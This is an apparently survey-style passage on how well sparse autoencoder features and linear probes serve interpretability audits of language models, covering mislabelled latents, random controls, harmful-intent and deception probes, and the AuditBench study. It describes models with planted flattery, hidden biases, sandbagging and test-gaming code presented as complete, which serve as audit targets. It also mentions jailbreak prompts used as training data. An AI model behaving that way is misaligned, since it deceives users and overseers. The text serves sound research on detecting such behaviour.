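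Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, which have 32,768 latents at each of the model's 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the labels. The researchers first reproduced the kind of success Templeton and colleagues had reported for Claude. A latent labelled as mentions of coffee fired on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, and its values were higher for sentences more closely related to coffee. Strengthening it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Labels for more abstract latents, such as those for regret and sadness and for hypothetical statements, also held up.

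Other labels did not:

| Label, shortened | What the latent responded to |
|---|---|
| Coffee | The letters "coff", including in "coffin" |
| Morocco | The letters "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | The word "exposure", including in photography |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison" |
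| Climate change | Over 96% of all tokens |

In the first case, the label is wrong, but the latent has a consistent effect that matches what makes it fire. When the researchers suppressed the latent in a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided the word "coffin" and used words like "casket" instead. Ronge and colleagues argue that such cases undermine the claim that SAEs find human concepts. A more accurate label would be easy to write, but it would not help an auditor who needs a latent for a concept, because this one responds to a string of letters.

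Differences between labels can also be misleading. Five latents in layer 18 had labels about coffee, including one for cafés and one for coffee's cultural significance. The researchers chose ten terms to suit each label and compared the latents' total rescaled values on each set. The matching latent had the highest total for only two of the five sets, compared with one expected by chance. Conversely, three latents in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but fired on different words and affected the model's output differently.

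Some latents had values above 100 on the marker that opens every text, far above their values on ordinary words. The label for one of these latents was about money, and the label for another was about weight loss. Any audit tool that records a latent's highest value in each transcript should skip this marker, or it may record the same meaningless value every time.

Ronge and colleagues show that bad labels are easy to find in a widely used dictionary and cannot be identified from their wording alone. The study does not measure how common bad labels are, because the researchers picked their examples by hand and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample.

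### Plausible labels for a random model

One way to test a score is to apply it where there should be nothing to find. Heap and colleagues did this by training SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. For each SAE, they had a language model label 100 latents and tested the labels by fuzzing.

In the largest model, the label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference between the two in their one-layer model. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared. Label scores fell to about chance, so the test can detect some failures.

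The further control helps explain the result. A model with random weights usually still represents the same word in a similar way each time, so an SAE can learn latents for individual words. In the random models, single latents fired on "trainers", "papers" or "small", which made them easy to label. Some labels were inaccurate, though. One latent fired on "Stark", as in Tony Stark, but the labeller described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. An auditor who saw only that label might think the model had a concept of authority.

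Heap and colleagues found a simple measure that does separate the trained models from the random ones. For each latent, let *p* be the share of its total activation that falls on a given token of the vocabulary, measured over its top passages. The entropy is

−(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

A latent that fires only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some latents had both high entropy and good label scores. Latents in the random models tended to fire on a single word. An auditor can compute the entropy of any latent she plans to rely on, but high entropy alone doesn't prove that the latent represents an abstract concept, because a latent that fires on unrelated words would have it too.

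The researchers note that SAEs may still find much more in trained models than in random ones. Other evidence suggests that they do. For example, in the GPT-2 experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, latents were much less stable across seeds when the model's weights were random. But the Pythia result means that a high average label score is not enough to infer that an SAE's dictionary consists of concepts the model has learned.

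### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. They built three controls:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights. Training can set each latent's threshold and direction, but not the pattern in the activations that makes it fire.
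- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and lets them move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

They compared the controls with fully trained SAEs on four tests, including explained variance and the label score. The third test, sparse probing, picks the one latent that best separates texts with a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from texts without it. It then measures the accuracy of a classifier based on that latent.

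The fourth, causal editing, tests whether one fact can be changed without disturbing others. The researchers use a trained filter to choose which latent values for "Paris" to replace with those for "Tokyo". If they are trying to change only the country, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the rest.

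The best control had a label score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The table gives the results of the other tests for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B.

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

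Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their result when they say that the controls match the fully trained SAEs. The best control differs from test to test, and none comes close on every test. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Still, the gaps are small given that the controls are supposed to lack learned directions or learned firing patterns.

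### How random are the controls?

Each control is only partly random, and a test may measure the trained part. A label describes when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder. The frozen decoder and soft-frozen decoder controls both have a fully trained encoder, so there is little reason to expect their labels or probing scores to be bad. The frozen encoder is a fairer test of labels, and its label scores were lower. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, whereas the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. Even this control takes a trained model's activations as input, so it is not surprising that some random directions pick out recognisable kinds of text.

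The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. Let **r** be a latent's random starting direction and **c** the direction of a concept, both of length one and at right angles. Training can move the latent to

**d** = 0.8**r** + 0.6**c**

This new direction has length one and a cosine of 0.8 with **r**, so it is allowed. Its cosine with the concept is 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept has practically no chance of having a cosine of 0.8 or more with any latent's starting direction. Their calculation is correct, but it only rules out a close match. Training can still bring a latent to a cosine of 0.6 with a concept, which is enough to capture much of it.

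Two further results support the researchers' view. First, they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the largest possible cosine with **c** in this example from 0.6 to about 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the probing score fell by 0.02. Second, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training steps, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its directions had barely moved from their random starting points. Much of an SAE's reconstruction score may therefore come from learning to combine nearly random directions rather than from finding meaningful ones.

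In Llama-3-8B, the causal editing test barely distinguishes a working SAE from a useless one. One control had an explained variance of zero and a probing score of exactly 0.5, which is chance, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs, which seems right. Their simulation showed that good scores don't guarantee a good dictionary. If an SAE with a known defect scores nearly as well as a normal one, a high score can't rule out that defect. Developers could make their scores more informative by publishing them with the results of all three controls.

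### Do better labels go with better steering?

If labels captured what a latent does inside the model, dictionaries with better labels should also be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, using 90 SAEs on three open models, with five designs and six levels of L0. They scored labels much as Korznikov and colleagues did. To score steering, they had a language model give each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the labelled concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

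The researchers compared every pair of SAEs and checked whether the one with better labels also steered better. They summarised the results with Kendall's τ, which, leaving ties aside, is

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

The rank correlation (τ) between SAEs' label quality and their steering performance was about 0.30, which means the SAE with better labels was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries, with a τ of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, and there was no clear correlation at an L0 of 160 or more. Each of these groups contained only 15 SAEs, so the differences between them are uncertain.

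Many latents have little effect on the output, so Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with latents that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token. This roughly doubled the average steering scores, but they were still low, between 0.29 and 0.40 out of 2. Meanwhile, τ fell to 0.08, which means the two rankings agreed on about 54% of pairs. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.22, which is consistent with no link or a weak one.

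The study shows that label scores are a poor way to choose a dictionary for steering experiments. This makes sense, because a label is based on when a latent fires, not on what later layers do with its direction. The study compares whole dictionaries, so an auditor can't use it to judge whether the better-labelled of two latents in the same dictionary will steer better.

### Checks that carry more weight

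An auditor can improve on the standard label test by choosing harder passages. For a latent labelled "coffee", she could include passages about coffins and passages about espresso that never use the word "coffee". For one labelled "concealing a failed test", she could use transcripts in which a model reports a failed test honestly, and others in which it conceals a failure without using the word "test". She would probably learn more from ten or twenty passages of each kind than from another hundred random ones. She should write them herself or take them from new transcripts, since passages that resemble the labeller's examples are likely to have the same gaps.

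Even a demanding test of a feature's label can't replace an intervention. Ronge and colleagues note that in Claude 3 Sonnet, a quick estimate of the effect of switching off a latent predicted that effect much better than the latent's value did. They argue that safety research should focus more on how reliably a latent changes the output, much as regulators approve a drug on evidence about patients without fully knowing how it works.

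But a single successful intervention is weak evidence. In the same study, slightly strengthening a tennis latent changed the model's answer about its favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a larger increase produced tennis. A latent for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at one strength and tea at a slightly higher one. An auditor who tried only one strength could have drawn the wrong conclusion about either latent. Auditors should test several strengths and decide beforehand what result would count against the label.

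An auditor also needs held-out cases and controls. The trained filter in the causal editing test can search the whole dictionary for latents that produce the desired change, which may be why some of the partly random SAEs do so well. She can avoid this problem by choosing one latent first and then testing it on transcripts she didn't use to choose it. Suppose that removing the "concealing a failed test" latent reduces concealment from 40% to 15% of new runs, while removing any of 20 other latents with similar values leaves it between 36% and 43%. This would be good evidence that the latent contributes to concealment. If removing the other latents also reduced concealment to about 15%, then any disturbance of this size probably disrupts the behaviour, and the result would not support the label.

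## Sparse autoencoders compared with linear probes

An auditor who already knows which concept she is looking for can collect labelled examples and train a linear probe on the raw activations instead of searching for an SAE latent. Two research groups compared these approaches in 2025 and found that SAE latents usually did no better than probes and often did worse. One of the groups, at Google DeepMind, cut back its research on SAEs partly because of these results.

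### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text. The questions range from easy ones, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B and took the last token's activation in layer 20, where ordinary probes did best on average. They repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

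To build an SAE probe, they passed these activations through a public SAE and compared each latent's average value on positive and negative training examples. They kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences and fitted a linear classifier to their values. The five competing methods, which included an ordinary linear probe and a small neural network, used the raw activations.

The researchers scored each classifier by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

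With so many datasets and methods, some SAE probes will score highest by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this with a test they call the "quiver of arrows". In it, a hypothetical practitioner trains every method she has, picks the one with the best score on validation data, and uses it on test data. They compare her test score with and without SAE probes among her options. Suppose a linear probe scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.90 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.88. Adding the SAE probe changes her choice and lowers her test score from 0.90 to 0.88.

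With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and her average test score would fall slightly. This was not very surprising, because ordinary probes need little help when data are plentiful. The researchers had hoped SAE probes would have an advantage in harder conditions, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents should overfit less. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made positive examples as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain in any of these conditions.

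The researchers also tested eight datasets in which the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, and SAE probes often did worse than linear probes on these. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations of the texts. The latent did not fire on the French phrase.

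Irrelevant latents could also have caused such failures. To check, the researchers had a language model rank the latents in three SAE probes by how relevant their labels were, then dropped the least relevant. Scores on the new texts rose by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than they had fallen. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from latents that concern the right concept but stop responding to it on unfamiliar text.

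Dictionary size made little difference between about 16,000 and 1 million latents, but a higher L0 (more latents active per token) helped. The L0 result fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's evidence that many public dictionaries have too few active latents. Newer designs helped less than their better reconstruction might suggest. Across eight designs published in 2023 and 2024, scores rose slightly with publication date, but the trend was not statistically significant.

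### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a single safety task, detecting whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and about 4,000 training prompts. They added jailbreaks, texts meant to get a model to ignore its safeguards, to some harmful requests. They also put harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising dangerous vocabulary. A further 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that did not appear in training.

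A linear probe was perfect on familiar prompts and scored about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training examples. Combining about 20 latents was enough for near-perfect results on familiar prompts, but distinctly worse results than the linear probe's on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected a probe with few latents to generalise better than the linear probe.

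One possible reason was that the SAEs had been trained on ordinary text and lacked concepts specific to conversations. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half of the gap. Training SAEs from scratch on chat data did about as well, and adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data made no clear difference.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. On unfamiliar prompts, these probes scored 0.048 lower than probes trained on the raw activations when the reconstructions came from the original SAE, and 0.039 lower when they came from a fine-tuned one. On test prompts like those used in training, the gap was only about 0.002, so an auditor who tested only on such prompts would have seen almost no sign of a problem.

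This result helps separate two possible causes. If **w** is the probe's weight vector, *a* its constant, and **d**ᵢ the direction of latent *i*, the probe's score on a reconstruction is

**w** · **x̂** + *a* = *z*₁(**w** · **d**₁) + *z*₂(**w** · **d**₂) + … + a constant

This is a weighted sum over every latent in the dictionary, so using too few latents can't explain the loss. Some information that helps with unfamiliar prompts must be in the reconstruction error, or at least be harder for a linear probe to read after reconstruction.

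A drop of 0.048 can matter a great deal to an auditor who can tolerate few false alarms. Suppose the probe's scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of the same width, and the auditor sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts exceed it. The probe then catches about 98% of harmful prompts at an AUROC of 0.999, but only about half at 0.951.

### What DeepMind decided

Smith and colleagues announced that they would deprioritise fundamental research on SAEs. They said their own results alone would not have justified this, but other groups had found similar weaknesses in probing, steering, and making models forget dangerous knowledge. They reasoned that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods. They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but they planned to keep them as a tool, particularly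 for exploring failures that nobody understands.

In December 2025 the team concluded in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that its prediction about better generalisation had been largely wrong, and that it would have learned faster in 2024 by testing SAEs on practical tasks instead of improving reconstruction and sparsity. The same month, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a very large public collection of SAEs and related tools for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters. It addresses some of the first collection's weaknesses by using Matryoshka training and including tools made for the chat versions. DeepMind evidently still expects other researchers to find SAEs useful.

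### Why the latents did worse

Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts that the model uses. Even a perfect dictionary would then have no latent for it, and 20 latents might not be enough to approximate it. A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues imagined that the model has its own slightly different concept, "schmarmful intent", which matches the benchmark's labels 98% of the time. A linear probe trained on the labels can fit the benchmark's concept instead of the model's, which is the one an SAE would correctly find. The commenter suggested predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, as a fairer test.

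If SAE features capture the model's own concepts, that would partly justify using SAEs in an audit. An auditor who wants to predict a model's behaviour may care more about the model's concepts than about her own. But if she has to enforce a rule about harmful requests, she needs a detector for what the rule covers.

Another explanation is that the dictionary lacks some of the concepts that make up harmful intent. The gain from chat data and the loss on reconstructions both support this. Dictionary size hardly mattered in the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but a larger dictionary trained on the same text may still lack the same concepts.

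The dictionary may also contain the right concepts in distorted form. The "living room" latent, for example, represents the phrase in English but not in French. Absorption and hedging could have similar effects.

Smith and colleagues add that misleading patterns in the training data may have latents just as clean as those for the concept. If so, restricting a probe to a few latents would not make it more likely to use the right ones. They suspect that several of these explanations are true at once. Better autoencoder training could fix a missing or distorted latent, but it would not help if the model has no simple representation of the concept.

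### Is the problem the dictionary or the method?

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) defend sparse decomposition but accept that SAEs do it badly. They argue that linear probes also have a weakness when a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. If a model stores a million concepts and 100 are active at once, a nonlinear method needs activations of about 920 numbers to recover the active concepts, and a linear one needs about 20,000, leaving out constant factors. Activations in many language models have around 4,000 numbers.

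SAE latents' failure to beat linear probes was not inevitable, although it is often explained by lost information. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a reconstruction contains less total information than the original activation, which puts a classifier built on it at a disadvantage. But a linear probe can't use all the information in the activation, as the earlier example of two concepts stored in one number showed, and the encoder's ReLU could in principle let SAE latents recover more of it.

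Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this with artificial activations built from known concepts. Some concepts never occurred together in the training data but did in the test data. A classifier can do well in training by relying on a concept that usually accompanies the right one, but it then fails on the new combinations. Using the true directions and a slow search for the best code for each activation, they classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly. When the search method had to learn the directions itself, it reached 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but its advantage over the probe disappeared with more than several hundred concepts.

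SAE latents gave no consistent advantage at any scale. Keeping an SAE's directions but replacing its encoder with the slow search hardly improved the results, so the directions were the main problem. This agrees with the similar experiment by Engels and colleagues.

On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, the search method with its own learned dictionary averaged 95.79% accuracy over eight text-classification datasets, compared with 95.62% for linear probes and 94.63% for a TopK SAE. It beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the linear probe on six. The lead over linear probes is very small, and the test texts resembled the training texts. No public benchmark in ordinary language withholds known combinations of concepts, so the proposed advantage on new combinations remains untested outside simulations, and auditors can't yet count on it.

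### Layers, tokens and baselines

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh, the two lead researchers on Kantamneni and colleagues' test, discussed several objections to its setup with a commenter. One was that they had used the same layer for every task and had chosen it because the baselines did well there. A model might represent some concepts cleanly only at another layer, which would hurt an SAE probe more than a linear probe, because a linear probe can combine many weak clues. The researchers agreed that this favours linear probes somewhat but doubted that it would change the results much. Nobody in the exchange had run the comparison across several layers, so the objection remains unresolved.

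The commenter also argued that even an ideal SAE might do worse than a linear probe, because a task may depend on many small concepts or on one that the model does not represent. The reply accepted that the results matter little to someone who wants SAEs only for discovery. However, SAEs are still less useful for many practical tasks if they find the model's concepts but not the ones people need.

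Another objection is that evidence for a concept may be spread over a whole text, while the main tests used only the last token. Researchers at Anthropic had taken each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt and reported a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biological misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this method on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2% when the SAE probes also used only the last token.

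They then gave the baselines access to the whole text as well, using an attention probe. It learns a direction **q** that determines how much weight each token gets and a direction **v** that measures the concept there. Its score is

*a*₁(**v** · **x**₁) + *a*₂(**v** · **x**₂) + …

where **x**ₜ is the activation at token *t*. The weights *a*ₜ are positive, add up to one, and are larger for tokens where **q** · **x**ₜ is high. When the researchers could choose between last-token and whole-text versions of each method, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. Most of the apparent advantage had come from reading more tokens. In DeepMind's task, reading the whole prompt helped only a little, possibly because the model collects information about harmful intent at the marker that ends the user's turn.

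Subhash and Josh write that SAEs looked promising several times during their project, but the advantage disappeared each time they built a stronger baseline. On some noisy datasets, for example, SAE probes seemed to do better until the researchers had to choose between methods without looking at the test scores.

Later work has not overturned these findings. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They compared the negative results with a positive one, in which SAE classifiers beat baselines that used only the last token. They conclude that the choice of baseline matters, but that researchers can't attribute the whole disagreement to it without also matching the models, data and classifiers. For a known target, they recommend comparing SAE probes with supervised probes that have access to the same information.

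They also report a large gap in controlling which language Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes in. Steering with the difference between average activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, compared with 42.3 for the same method applied to SAE latents. The two versions used different layers, so the choice of layer may explain part of the gap.

### Detection and discovery

The strongest case for SAEs is that a probe can detect only a concept that someone has already chosen to look for. Peng and colleagues use this to explain why results for SAEs have been mixed. The negative results come from tasks that start with a known concept, such as detecting mentions of dogs or making a model more flattering, while the positive ones come from tasks that aim to discover unknown concepts, such as which features of a headline make people click on it.

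In the headline study, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, selected latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model label them. The labels became hypotheses, such as that headlines about protests get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using older topic-finding methods, and people rated them more helpful. A similar study of the human ratings used to train language models found that raters often preferred toxic answers, a surprising result that an auditor would want to know about.

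Unreliable latents can still be useful for discovery because researchers can check each hypothesis without them. A researcher who suspects that protests attract clicks can label every headline about protests directly and count the clicks. Her estimate would be unaffected even if the latent had missed half of those headlines, whereas a detector with the same fault would miss half the cases.

However, this check catches only false leads. If the dictionary has no latent for the most important concept, the researcher never gets a hypothesis about it to check. The coverage problems described in earlier sections therefore affect discovery at least as much as detection. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that some people consider known concepts more important, and that SAEs may still improve at detecting them.

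It is also uncertain whether SAEs are the best way to generate hypotheses about a model. A commenter on the DeepMind post noted that auditors can often get a good enough explanation by studying a model's outputs, without first training a dictionary. Positive results from headlines don't settle this, because that work aimed to understand a set of texts, not a model's hidden behaviour.

In the same discussion, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, proposed a use for SAEs between detection and discovery. Sometimes an auditor knows what she is worried about but can't collect examples that isolate it. For example, a model's answers might come from its own estimate of what is correct or from its prediction of what people believe is correct. As long as the people are right, both mechanisms produce the same answers, so no label separates them. An SAE might still have latents for the two mechanisms.

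Marks and colleagues had shown something similar with a profession classifier that had learned to rely on gender. They used latent labels to find and remove the gender information without examples labelled for gender. Another participant doubted that the problem would be common, since people who invest heavily in interpretability could also invest in better data. Marks conceded that simply deleting certain words had also worked well on the profession task. The argument is still reasonable for concepts such as honesty, which are hard to label correctly.

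### How labelled data shape a probe

Supervised probes avoid many of the problems with dictionaries, but they depend heavily on their training examples. DeepMind's researchers noticed this when one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts in an early version of their data seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless set contained questions, but the harmful prompts were all instructions. A linear probe trained on this data could have scored well by detecting questions, then failed on harmful questions.

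Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before their main comparison. SAEs helped clean the data, so they contributed to the excellent result for linear probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written texts, where a latent for punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space.

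Kantamneni and colleagues later found the same flaw without an SAE. They ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation. Kantamneni and Engels say that the SAE tools made the search considerably easier. They also expect the probe-only method to fail on some datasets, for instance if the misleading clue is only the second or third most important one.

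Wrong labels are another source of error. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, a single latent for ungrammatical text was considerably more accurate than a linear probe. The researchers used the labels to choose the latent but not to train the SAE, which may be why the latent reproduced fewer of the labeling errors.

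Even with correct labels, a probe may learn features of one situation that don't carry over to another. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with examples of deception in role play. They tested it on three other datasets, where it scored between 0.606 and 0.874. Separate probes trained on each of those datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950. The activations therefore contained information about deception, but the role-play probe had learned the wrong combination of features for detecting it in the new datasets.

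Yoo and Skapars tried to fix this by limiting the directions the probe could use. They found the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are the directions along which the activations varied most. A language model described each component from its strongest and weakest examples and judged whether the contrast would apply outside role play. The researchers kept the 19 best-rated components and trained a new probe on those alone. The table compares this probe with the original, and with components chosen using labels from the new dataset, on the two tests where the original probe did worst. One test involves a model's report on insider trading, and the other sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly.

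| Test dataset | Original probe | Components chosen by description | Components chosen with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

Labels for directions can therefore sometimes make a supervised probe more reliable. DeepMind had hoped for a similar benefit from SAEs, although these directions came from a much simpler method. The gain on sandbagging was small, and the study covers one model and one training dataset.

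Probes also depend on settings. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on large weights, and in *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) varied its strength for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Training accuracy stayed at 98% or higher, but the 30 SAE latents with the most influence on the probe changed. Only about four were the same with the strongest penalty as with no penalty. This may not matter to an auditor who uses a probe only to detect a concept, but she should be careful when explaining which concepts the probe relies on.

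A second experiment in the same study tested whether the model uses the information a probe reads. The researchers took a different truth probe, with an AUROC of 0.98, and told the model to answer factual questions falsely. Removing the probe's whole direction from the activations changed the model's answer on about 18% of statements. Removing the 16 latents that best matched the direction changed 6%. Removing another set of 16, chosen because they both matched the direction well and seemed to influence the answer, changed 12%, even though it shifted the probe's score less. The probe's direction did affect the model's answers, but the latents that contributed most to the probe's weights were often not the ones that affected the answers most.

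### Auditing a known question

An auditor who can state her question and collect good examples should start with a linear probe on the raw activations. The probe takes little compute, avoids the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction losses, and does not depend on whether a dictionary contains the concept. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses supervised probes to detect sabotage and deception that the model does not put into words. Its probes read six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model, so the auditor does not have to choose a single layer.

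An SAE can help an auditor prepare the data for a linear probe. Before training the probe, she can look at which latents differ most between her positive and negative examples. If she is studying whether a model suspects a test and the top latents concern numbered lists or the word "evaluation", she should rewrite the examples. DeepMind's researchers note that an SAE for a different model can also reveal such flaws, because they are properties of the text.

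An auditor who trains a linear probe should test it on whole kinds of situation that she left out of training, rather than on a random share of her examples. For instance, she could train it on tests involving code and check it on tests involving medical advice. With a random split, Yoo and Skapars would probably have seen excellent results from their deception probe and no sign that it would do little better than chance on sandbagging.

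The result of this check determines how much the auditor can conclude when the probe does not fire. The table uses the earlier example, in which she thinks there is a 30% chance that the concept is present, with the same bell curves and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| AUROC on the kind of prompt she audits | Cases the probe catches | Probability of the concept after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 98% | 1% |
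| 0.951 | 51% | 18% |
| 0.606 | 3% | 30% |

If a probe scores 0.999, its failure to fire nearly rules out the concept. The SAE in the earlier example could not rule out the concept because its dictionary might not have contained it. At 0.606, the score on sandbagging, a probe's failure to fire is almost worthless as evidence of absence. The auditor knows which score applies only if she has labelled examples that resemble the situation she is auditing. She has none for a hidden aim she has not yet identified, and she may not be sure how to label examples of a model's private suspicion that it is being tested.

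## What features have contributed in audits of language models

SAE features ought to help most when an auditor doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model, because the auditor then can't collect examples for a linear probe. Researchers have measured how much features help on models with a planted behaviour, where the right answer is known. Developers have also used features on their own models, where they need other evidence to check their findings.

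### AuditBench

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 test models. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular circumstances. One set of models gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another expresses scepticism about AI regulation only when someone brings up specific laws. The auditing agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, or 896 times per tool, and could always chat with the model as well.

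| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the inputs | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Dictating the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
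| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use the model's internals. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of target. The best internal tools were activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) and another form of steering. Each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. In the easiest group of models, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. In the hardest group, no tool of any kind gained more than 2.1 percentage points over chat.

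The SAE result partly reflects the particular instrument used. The choice of layer 50, the 50 generic prompts, the limit of 50 latents per token and the filter for common themes could each have removed the evidence. For example, generic prompts give a model little reason to treat anyone as an Anthropic researcher, and no internal tool helped with the models that favour Anthropic researchers. When the agent had the target write user messages, it usually found this behaviour, in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models, because some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic.

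SAEs did best on one of the models that oppose AI regulation. The agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE tool. The tool showed latents about AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias became clear. Activation oracles led to 14 successes on this model, and two of the prompting tools led to 15 each.

The gap in this example may be due to chance. If the SAE tool made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would occur less than 1% of the time on a given model, but the chance of at least one such gap among 56 models could be as high as 35%. The content of the latents makes chance a less likely explanation. The SAE tool may also have suited this model unusually well, because the model was one of the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to tune their tools.

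In another case, the tool reported relevant latents and the agent still failed. The model writes code that works only for the tests it expects, then presents it as a full solution. The tool reported a closely related latent, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked whether the model's code worked only for the expected tests. The latent's label described the topic of the behaviour but not what was wrong with it, so the agent still had to guess the most important part.

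A tool can produce relevant evidence without making the agent more successful, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Noise partly explains this gap. Agents that read the summaries from Petri questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and in half of these runs they used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri. Later tests with stronger models give little support for the idea that a more capable auditor would make better use of SAE output than Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

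### An audit with descriptions in prose

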